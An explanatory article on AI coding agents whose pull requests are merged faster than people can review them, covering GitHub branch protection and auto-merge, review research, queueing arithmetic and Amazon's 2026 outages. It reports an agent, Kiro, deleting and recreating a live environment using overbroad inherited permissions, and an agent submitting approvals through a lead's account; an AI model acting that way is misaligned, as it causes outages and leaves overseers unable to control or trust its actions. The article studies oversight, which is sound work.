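# AI-written changes merged faster than people can review them

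## How a change is reviewed and why review falls behind

In code review, a second person reads a proposed change to software before it joins the version everyone else uses. Fagan formalised the practice at IBM in 1976 as a six-stage inspection (Monperrus, *The End of Code Review*, 2026). Most teams now use a lighter form, which *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes as informal and asynchronous, with one or more developers looking over a colleague's change.

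That habit formed when people wrote the code, and writing took much longer than reading. Coding agents are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps and can submit the result themselves. An agent may now take a few minutes to produce a change that a person needs a quarter of an hour to read. Agents also edit network settings, because many organisations keep those as text files and handle them like code. When changes arrive faster than people can read them, some wait, some are skimmed, and some are merged before anyone has read them.

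### One firewall rule, from proposal to rollback

Suppose a company keeps the rules for its firewall, the system that decides which network traffic may pass, in a text file. The file is in a repository, which stores files and records every change to them. An engineer wants a new reporting server to read from the customer database and asks a coding agent to set this up. The agent adds one line to the file on a branch, a working copy separate from the main version, and opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can check before it is merged into the main version. But the agent has made a mistake, and its line gives the whole office network access to the database when only the reporting server needs it.

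Automated tests run next. They might check that the firewall can parse the file, that the new line doesn't contradict an older one, and that the reporting server can now reach the database. The faulty rule passes all three. On GitHub, where many companies keep their repositories, tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, when GitHub's own agent, Copilot, pushes a change, someone must therefore click a button before the tests run, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This slows the agent down, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that removes the click.

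Branch protection, a set of rules that administrators attach to the main version, determines whether a person must then approve the change. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a certain number of approvals from people with write access, and they can require the tests to pass. They can also cancel an approval if the change is altered afterwards, or require approval of the newest version from someone other than the last person to push. The last two options matter more with agents, because an agent told to fix a failing test may push new code minutes after a reviewer approved the old code.

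The approval should come from somebody who understands firewalls. A file named CODEOWNERS matches parts of the repository to people or teams, and GitHub automatically asks the owners for a review when a pull request touches their files. Their approval is required only if the branch rule makes it compulsory. GitHub's *About code owners* describes three other pitfalls. One owner's approval is enough, however many the file lists. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error, so a typing mistake can leave the firewall rules with no owner. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner of its own, or a pull request could remove the network team from it without the team's consent.

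A person can merge the change by hand once the gates are satisfied, or switch on auto-merge, which merges it when the required reviews are in and the tests have passed. Busy repositories often add a merge queue. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes how the queue takes pull requests in order of arrival and tests each one together with the main version and everything ahead of it. If another pull request, first in line, renames the database while the new firewall rule still uses the old name, each passes its tests alone but the two fail together. GitHub then removes the firewall change from the queue and retests the changes behind it without it. The queue catches clashes between changes but adds no human review, so a rule that is itself wrong will still get through if it passes its tests.

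Merging changes the text in the repository, and deployment then loads that text onto the working firewalls. A careful team uses a staged rollout, applying the rule at one office first and extending it to others only if nothing breaks. If something does break, the team rolls the firewalls back to their previous configuration. It also needs a revert, a later change that removes the bad line from the repository, or the next deployment will bring the line back.

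### The setting that lets a change through unread

Until November 2021, GitHub administrators who required pull requests also had to require approvals. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced an option to require a pull request without an approval, for teams that wanted the record and the tests but did not want to delay merging. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* still lists this option.

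When that setting is combined with auto-merge, tests are the only check before a change is merged. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes auto-merge as waiting for required reviews and required tests, so if no reviews are required, the faulty firewall rule enters the main version as soon as its tests pass. The tests can also check less than they appear to, because GitHub treats a required test that the system skipped as satisfied. With a feature called Agent Merge, the same kind of system that wrote a change can also fix and merge it. Once a person enables the feature, GitHub's agent repairs failing tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and, in the desktop app, merges as soon as the rules allow.

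Requiring an approval does not guarantee that a person reviews every change. Branch protection exempts administrators by default, and the newer rulesets let a company put teams or apps on a bypass list. The approval can also come from an AI reviewer, which examines a pull request and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, has been able to approve pull requests since September 2026. This ability is off unless an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can limit it to chosen files (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A company could sensibly let Copilot approve changes to documentation and leave the firewall directory to the network team. But if a repository requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's, every change can be approved without a person having read any of them.

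### What review is for

The obvious purpose of review is to find defects, but the evidence that people are good at this is weaker than review's universal adoption suggests. According to Monperrus's summary, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft valued review mainly for catching defects, yet their comments mostly concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, concluded that reviewers rarely caught deep errors of logic. A person reading the new firewall rule will probably not trace how it interacts with several hundred others, which software is better suited to do.

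A reviewer's questions about intent are harder to replace. Review is often the last time two people have to agree on what they are building. A reviewer might ask why a reporting tool needs the live database when the company keeps a copy for reporting. Tests would not reveal this problem, because they check whether a change does what somebody decided it should do.

Review also spreads knowledge. A reviewer who has read the rule knows it exists, which is useful if the database behaves strangely six months later. Feng and colleagues found teaching of some kind in 27.41% of pull requests in open-source projects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites this figure and makes the reasonable prediction that a junior developer who asks a chatbot about a change, instead of debating it with its author, will learn less from it.

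Finally, review makes someone answerable. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability among colleagues as something like a social contract, in which the team shares responsibility for the code. When a language model reviewed their code, they felt answerable only to their own standards. If the firewall rule exposes customer data, the company can identify who else judged it safe when a colleague approved it, but not when only Copilot did.

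Monperrus makes an unusually blunt case against human review. He thinks agents can find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its code more cheaply than people can. They can examine every change using the full history and test suite, and write an explanation when it is merged. His paper relies on other people's results, and its case on defects is stronger than its case on knowledge, because an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it. He grants that teams would lose informal conversation, and he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. A rule opening a customer database would be a good candidate for human approval.

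### Unread, barely read, or read by the wrong person

An unread merge happens before any person has read the change. A rubber-stamp approval looks different in the records because a person approved the change, but that person barely read it, if at all. Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of agents' work tends to become rubber-stamping because the code looks plausible, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The study he cites for this claim predates coding agents.

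*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company, whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months, the company had nearly reached the goal. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals with no comment. Such approvals are only a rough sign of careless review, since a correct one-line change needs no comment, but the added pull requests were larger than before, which makes that explanation less likely. The revert rate stayed flat, so there was no visible increase in broken changes, but it would not capture defects that nobody has noticed or a team's loss of familiarity with its own code.

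Approval by the person who prompted the agent is harder to classify. That person may have read every line. But an engineer who asked for database access and forgot to mention that only one server needed it will probably overlook the same detail when reading the result. GitHub does not count the prompter's approval of Copilot's work towards the required number and requires another reviewer. Researchers have not agreed on whether to count such approvals as independent review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of independent review for agents' pull requests is above the human rate if the prompter counts as an independent reviewer, and below it if the prompter counts as an author checking their own work. Any measurement of how often changes are merged unread depends on similar choices.

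In post-merge review, a reviewer still reads the change, but only after it has been merged. That may be soon enough for a feature that customers will not see until next week. But if the company deploys firewall rules automatically on merging, a rule that mistakenly opens a database to the whole office will already have been in effect overnight when a reviewer reads it the next morning.

### The queue in numbers

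In an example with invented numbers, four reviewers each spend an hour a day reading changes, and each change takes 15 minutes, so together they can read 16 a day. If 10 changes arrive each day, no backlog builds up. If agents raise that to 25, the backlog grows by 9 a day and reaches 180 after 20 working days.

Trouble starts well before 16, because changes do not arrive at even intervals and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply standard queueing theory to people checking AI drafts, treating the team as a single pool of attention. Their average wait before anyone starts reading is the product of three terms:

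wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average reading time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and the reading time is that of the whole team working as one, or a sixteenth of a day in the example. The term c² measures how much reading times vary: it is their variance divided by the square of their average. When c² equals 1, adding the reading itself to the wait leaves a very simple formula:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

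With 16 changes a day of capacity and an eight-hour working day, it gives these delays:

| Changes arriving per day | Capacity in use | Mean time until a reviewer finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 14 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 15 | 94% | 1 working day |
| 15.5 | 97% | 2 working days |

When arrivals rise by 50%, from 10 changes a day to 15, the delay becomes six times as long. A manager who sees reviewers keeping up at 12 a day has little warning of how long the delay will be at 15.

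Variation in review time makes the wait longer, and Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI drafts to add variation. Most drafts need only a quick check, but occasionally an error gets through and the same team later has to do a long repair. If checking takes 10 minutes and one change in 20 later takes another 100 minutes to repair, the average is still 15 minutes and capacity is still 16 changes a day, but c² rises to about 2.1 and the wait before reading grows by more than half.

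At 25 arrivals a day, waiting will not clear the backlog. To keep up, the reviewers must cut their reading time to 9.6 minutes a change or let 9 changes a day through unread. These figures only balance the averages, so with irregular arrivals the reviewers would have to go a little further. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance of missing an error falls steeply with the first minutes of checking and more slowly after that, so each minute cut lets more errors escape, and these come back as work. The model still implies that it is rational for an overloaded reviewer to check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. If reviewers behave this way, we would expect silent approvals like those at the company He and colleagues studied.

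*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for code review. Interviews suggested that the rising number of pull requests was pushing them to use it. The survey also found that 23% let AI-generated comments post automatically and unedited.

The other remedy is risk routing, which means sorting changes by estimated risk so that people read the risky ones and automated checks pass the rest. This removes the easy changes from human review, so the ones left take longer on average. If 15 of the 25 daily changes skip the reviewers and the other 10 take 25 minutes each, reviewers can finish 9.6 a day in the 240 minutes available. The queue then grows by two changes in a working week, compared with 45 without routing. At 15 minutes each, the 10 changes would have taken only 150 minutes a day. If the original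 25 averaged 15 minutes, the 15 easy ones needed only about 8 minutes each, so routing away 60% of the changes saved just a third of the reading time.

Results at Assembled, a customer support software company, were more encouraging than this arithmetic. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review there rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026, after engineers adopted coding agents. The company then let an automated reviewer approve low-risk pull requests. Merged pull requests reached 2.4 times their level before the agents, and large ones, which the automated reviewer generally did not approve, reached 3.5 times. Wang, the company's co-founder and technology chief, suspects that reviewers read hard changes better when small ones no longer interrupt them. If so, the 25 minutes in the example is too pessimistic, because reading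 time depends partly on what else is in the queue. The number of pull requests arriving for review also changed, because engineers began to split large changes into pieces that could qualify for automatic approval and to submit small improvements they would not have asked a colleague to review before. Wang describes the results as observational and the period as too short to settle the effect on bugs. He gives no reading times, and large changes would also have been merged faster if reviewers had read them less closely.

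## How often agents' pull requests are merged unread

Researchers can't directly measure whether a person read a change, so they rely on GitHub's records of public repositories, which show who opened a pull request, who commented on it or approved it, and when it was merged. Their estimates of the share of agents' pull requests with no human review range from about 12% to 84%, depending on the period, the repositories and what counts as a review. Most of the data come from 2025, when coding agents were new and much weaker than they are now, so these figures are better read as history than as a description of current practice.

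### The fall from half to an eighth

Agarwal and colleagues have the longest series. They sampled 3,000 public repositories that had at least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users, a rough sign of popularity) and pull requests from both agents and people between May and November 2025. They were able to retrieve the full histories of 2,860 of these up to February 2026, which included more than 2.5 million pull requests. They identified agents' pull requests by account names, branch names and marks in the code's history, so an agent's pull request with none of these signs would be counted as a person's.

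In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% to 13%. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Teams seem to have merged agents' work without checking it at first and then begun to treat it more like a colleague's, though the agents and the projects using them also changed over the same months.

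The 12% figure pools all pull requests, so busy projects dominate it. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged the rates of individual projects over the whole period, the average share without human review was 34.5% for agents' pull requests and 30.5% for people's. This average includes the early months and gives a project with a handful of merges as much weight as one with thousands. The median project's rate was close to zero in every month, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merging.

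### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also broke down who took part in each review, again averaging across projects:

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, the table shows that somebody other than the author examined 65.5% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of people's. If that developer doesn't count, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%.

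The fall to 12% also depends on this choice, because a pull request counts as reviewed even if only the person who invoked the agent was involved. In the firewall example, a comment from the engineer who wrote the faulty request would count as review. Agarwal and colleagues found a modest increase in second readers over time, but most of the improvement came from more pull requests getting some review.

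Most of the other studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its most used subset covers 33,596 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. Even for the same pull requests, estimates of how many were reviewed vary with what counts as a review. According to Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Many of those accounts belong to AI reviewers. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. Another 23% had only AI reviewers, and 61.4% had no recorded review.

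The other 84% had no visible human involvement, but Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone approved it, and they include pull requests that nobody merged. The gap between agents' and people's pull requests disappeared when they compared the two within the same repositories. Agents' pull requests received some review slightly more often than people's (71% against 65%), and a person took part about equally often (30.1% against 30.8%). The low overall rate therefore seems to depend more on where people use agents than on how a given project treats agents' pull requests.

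About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on pull requests written by people. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code, or may only have noticed that a test failed.

GitHub's records can also overstate human review. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers 263 merges made in the first half of October 2026 at Bashi AI, a financial software startup in London. Every merge had an approval from an account other than the pull request author's, but for 71 of them the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Manji, who was the technical lead, sometimes made the decision and sometimes left it to the agent, without recording which. This is one small company, but a researcher working from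 GitHub's records would have counted all 71 as human approvals.

### What a six-minute merge proves

Merge times seem to provide a measure that doesn't depend on these definitions. Russo reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. The share was 80% among those with no review or comment, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

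Six minutes is little time to review a change for anyone who first sees it when the pull request opens. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) studied about 112,000 pull requests from June to August 2025 in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They found that the median human pull request changed about 60 lines and the median one from Claude Code changed 376. A reviewer could read 60 lines in six minutes, but reading 376 would mean about a line a second, with no time to stop and think. For larger changes, a very fast merge is therefore good evidence that no second person reviewed the code carefully after it was submitted.

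A fast merge is much weaker evidence that the developer who invoked the agent didn't read the code, because merge time is measured only from when the pull request opens. Codex opens one only after a person tells it to, and that person can read the code in the chat window first. The median Codex pull request in the same sample was merged half a minute after opening, compared with 24 minutes for a human one. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the changes may have been simple, or that developers had already reviewed them and used the pull request only to deliver the code. Three quarters of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, many of them presumably personal projects with no second person to review the code.

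This matters for the 57.7% because Codex opened most of the pull requests in the AIDev subset, about 21,800 of roughly 33,600 by the count in *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026). The six-minute figure therefore largely reflects how people used one product in the middle of 2025.

Two other measures also leave open whether anyone read the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work through the developer's own account, so in many of these cases the developer who invoked the agent merged its work. The author and approver were therefore not separate, but the developer may still have read the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests,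 79.1% of which showed no exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. Some of these may have had a reviewer who read the code and found nothing to correct.

### Agents, projects and kinds of change

Review rates differ widely between agents. Chung and Hassan traced 29,585 AIDev pull requests from opening to merging or closing. About 90% of Copilot's entered a review phase, as did roughly half of Cursor's and Devin's, while 76.5% of Codex's were merged or closed without one. A request for review is enough to enter the phase, so the 90% may include pull requests that no person reviewed. A thorough review and a 30-second approval also look the same in GitHub's event log.

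The evidence that Copilot's design makes people review more is mixed. Chung and Hassan looked separately at 34 repositories that used both Copilot, Cursor or Devin and Codex or Claude Code. In these repositories, a person approved the merge more often for Codex and Claude Code (59.6%) than for the other three (49.7%), the opposite of what the overall figures suggest. "Approved" here means only that a person's account carried out the merge. Still, part of the apparent difference between agents must come from the projects that adopt them.

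Russo estimated that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited, even after he allowed for the size of the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its popularity and age. They accounted for nearly four-fifths of the variation in whether a pull request drew any review or comment, although he used a different kind of model for yes-or-no outcomes, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. Repositories also differed more in how quickly they dealt with agents' pull requests than with people's. Only 7 of the 316 repositories he checked had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent submitted one.

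How often agents' pull requests go unreviewed also depends on the kind of change. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects were sorting agents' work by perceived risk, an informal version of risk routing. If so, leaving so many test changes unreviewed is questionable, because a bad test can let later faults through even if it doesn't break the product when it is merged.

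### Is human review recovering or eroding?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habituation at the Gate* that individual reviewers are taking less care, although the fall in unreviewed merges suggests the opposite. They used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones.

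The shift is larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' histories. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think pull requests were waiting longer in a queue and then getting less attention. The queueing model in the previous section would predict the same for overloaded reviewers.

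They checked several other explanations. The pull requests had not become smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. A reviewer's experience with agents predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the explanation that reviewers were only responding to better agents.

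It does not rule that idea out, however. The agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of their code. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of habituation because, they argue, reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, further weakens the case for habituation. It also found a rise in approvals, but reviewers' comments stayed about the same length and became no less varied, specific or actionable with experience.

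Evidence on the quality of the code is mixed. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones from popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. But Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrote more of the agents' code than of people's in the weeks after merging. Neither result shows whether the reviewers in 2025 were right to approve more.

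The results of Agarwal and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as a disagreement over whether oversight is consolidating or eroding. One study measures whether any person took part in a review, and the other measures what experienced reviewers did during reviews. A project could have a person review every pull request but look less closely each month. The study periods also barely overlap, because the data on individual reviewers end in July 2025, when unreviewed merges were only beginning to fall.

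Other work suggests that people who do review agents' code are fairly demanding. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, though what reviewers report may differ from what they do. Both findings compare agents with people and don't track scrutiny over time. The best-supported conclusion is that more agent pull requests received some human attention by early 2026, but it is unknown whether that attention became more or less careful.

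There is little data for later months. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an online index of agents' activity on GitHub, covers merged pull requests in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Amplifying reports that 44.3% of 230 such pull requests had no human reviewer between 7 May and 5 June 2026, and 54.5% of 268 had none between 16 July and 14 August.

A rise of ten percentage points would be slightly more than chance usually produces if the figures came from simple random samples, each with a margin of error of about six points. The index instead takes up to 120 pull requests per agent, however much people use that agent, so its overall rate depends heavily on which agents it includes. An agent called ZCode, with a human reviewer on only 13.3% of its pull requests, appears in the later list but not in the earlier one. Human review of Cursor's pull requests also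 fell from 87.5% to 70.7% while that of Claude Code's rose from 33.3% to 44.4%, and each of these rates is based on only part of a sample of 120. Amplifying labels the index a preview and warns that its numbers can change.

These counts show little more than that merging without a human reviewer was still common in mid-2026. In particular, they don't show that the improvement up to February had reversed. The samples for most agents have one pull request per repository, so they are more comparable to Agarwal and colleagues' average across projects (34.5%) than to their pooled figure (12%). The summer figures are still higher than 34.5%, but the gap is small enough that differences in sampling and definition could account for it.

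### Private companies

Public repositories are a poor guide to code review in companies, which can require approvals and usually have colleagues available to give them. Researchers rarely see company records like those He and colleagues had, so the wider evidence comes mainly from surveys. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported the results in November. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and would clearly benefit from a finding that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

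Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Many companies evidently do both, so 47% is not the share of companies that merge code unread. Both figures are shares of respondents and cannot be converted into a share of pull requests. "Most or all" could describe a company that reviews every change or one that merges two in five without manual review.

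The answers about understanding are less reassuring than the 82%. Of those surveyed, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as those written by people. Also, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, which is a problem for any company that wants people to read only the risky ones.

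CodeRabbit itself already ships most of its low-risk, low-impact changes without human review, its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to go through human reviewers until their record improves. Few of the companies in the survey could run such a scheme at present. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach customers, and 24% said their organisations track no measures of code review.

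## Amazon: disputed outages and the return of two-person review

Companies rarely explain publicly how a faulty change reached their running systems. Amazon did so twice in early 2026, after the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to some of its outages. Amazon denies that AI caused any of them. Some of the facts remain uncertain because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon, which sells AI coding tools, has published only brief replies. But the outages clearly had different causes, and closer review would not have prevented all of them.

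### An agent with too much access

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, use the tool to track their spending. Four people familiar with the incident told the Financial Times, whose account GeekWire summarises, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. They said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup that the service ran on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention, and described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

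In a reply published around 20 February, Amazon acknowledged the interruption but attributed it to user error. It said a role (a named set of permissions) had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon also stressed that the outage was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions. It said that no customers had asked about the outage and that computing, storage and databases had kept working. Last Week in AWS's sharply critical *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objects to the phrase "one of 39 regions" because Cost Explorer had gone down for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition.

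Accounts differ on whether anyone had to approve what Kiro did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys a change, but that this time it had inherited its operator's permissions, which a configuration error had made broader than intended. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that peer review was not mandatory until after the incident. These accounts could all be true if two-person approval was the usual practice but nothing enforced it when an agent worked with an engineer's permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory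 for access to production, the systems that customers use.

The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was at least partly about which division was involved.

### Two outages in one week of March

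Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Detailed accounts have appeared for two of them, on 2 March and 5 March, which are easy to confuse because Amazon's managers discussed both at the same meeting.

On 2 March, Amazon shoppers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider reportedly identified Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as one of the contributors.

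The outage on 5 March was far larger. Complaints rose sharply at about 2 p.m. New York time, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*, and the disruption lasted six hours. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account pages. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". The internal documents put the loss at about 6.3 million orders, with North American orders down 99%, according to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*. They traced the outage to a production change deployed without going through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. These reports do not link that change to an AI tool.

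If the leaked figures are right, the 5 March outage accounts for about 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents. The figures are probably estimates of how many orders Amazon would otherwise have received, and some shoppers presumably came back later. Still, the gap is so large that most of the reported damage very likely came from that outage, in which AI had no reported role.

### The deleted line about AI

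On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's retail technology, devoted part of a regular weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure broke a great deal. Roytburg reports that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting. The briefing also described generative AI tools as lacking fully established best practices and safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware.

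In a reply published the next day, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI and blames an engineering team's mistake, which Amazon's systems failed to contain. It also says that AWS was not involved, that reviewing outages is a routine part of the weekly meeting, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.

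Amazon's reply does not give the date of the wiki incident. It was presumably the one on 2 March, since that is the incident for which the leaked documents named Q.

The deleted line and Amazon's reply could both be true. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if AI wrote none of the code. Amazon's reply also covers only one week's incidents, whereas the draft described a trend going back to the previous year.

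It is not known why the line disappeared. The document's author may have found that the evidence did not support it, or Amazon may have wanted to avoid blaming tools that it sells and wants its engineers to use. The draft is some evidence against AI, since somebody preparing a senior meeting thought it was a factor, but the draft listed other factors too. The published accounts do not compare how often AI-assisted changes and other changes cause outages. Without that comparison, a rise in outages could mean only that engineers were shipping more changes, each about as risky as before.

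### Ninety days of extra approvals

Treadwell responded with what he called "controlled friction", a temporary set of rules for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* mentions ordering and payments among the functions covered. NDTV and The Mainstream describe the main measures, again from the internal documents:

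- Two people had to review a change before an engineer could make it.
- Engineers had to record every production change in an internal documentation and approval system, called Modeled Change Management.
- They also had to use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules.
- Directors and vice presidents had to audit how their teams wrote, approved and deployed changes to production.

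Amazon already had two-person review before the reset. The Mainstream reports that some teams had been skipping or relaxing it, so for them the reset mostly enforced an existing rule. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, both "deterministic" ones, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time, and "agentic" ones, which use AI.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this, and also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Its denials are compatible with the leaked documents if the two-reviewer rule applied to everyone who changed one of the 335 systems, with or without AI. But an engineer who used Q to change the checkout page would still have needed two reviewers, so Amazon's statement would be true only in the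 narrow sense that the rule did not single out AI-assisted changes.

It makes sense to apply such a rule to every change to a system, because if it covered only AI-assisted changes, someone would have to identify them. When an engineer reads an AI tool's advice and then types the change by hand, the code shows no sign of the tool's involvement. By Amazon's account, its one AI-related incident happened in roughly this way.

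The rule doubles the reading that each change needs, when reviewers are already short of time. Last Week in AWS similarly complains that the peer review Amazon introduced after the December outage depends on people whom Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, but Roytburg describes those cut in October as mostly middle managers, so it is unclear how much reviewing capacity Amazon lost.

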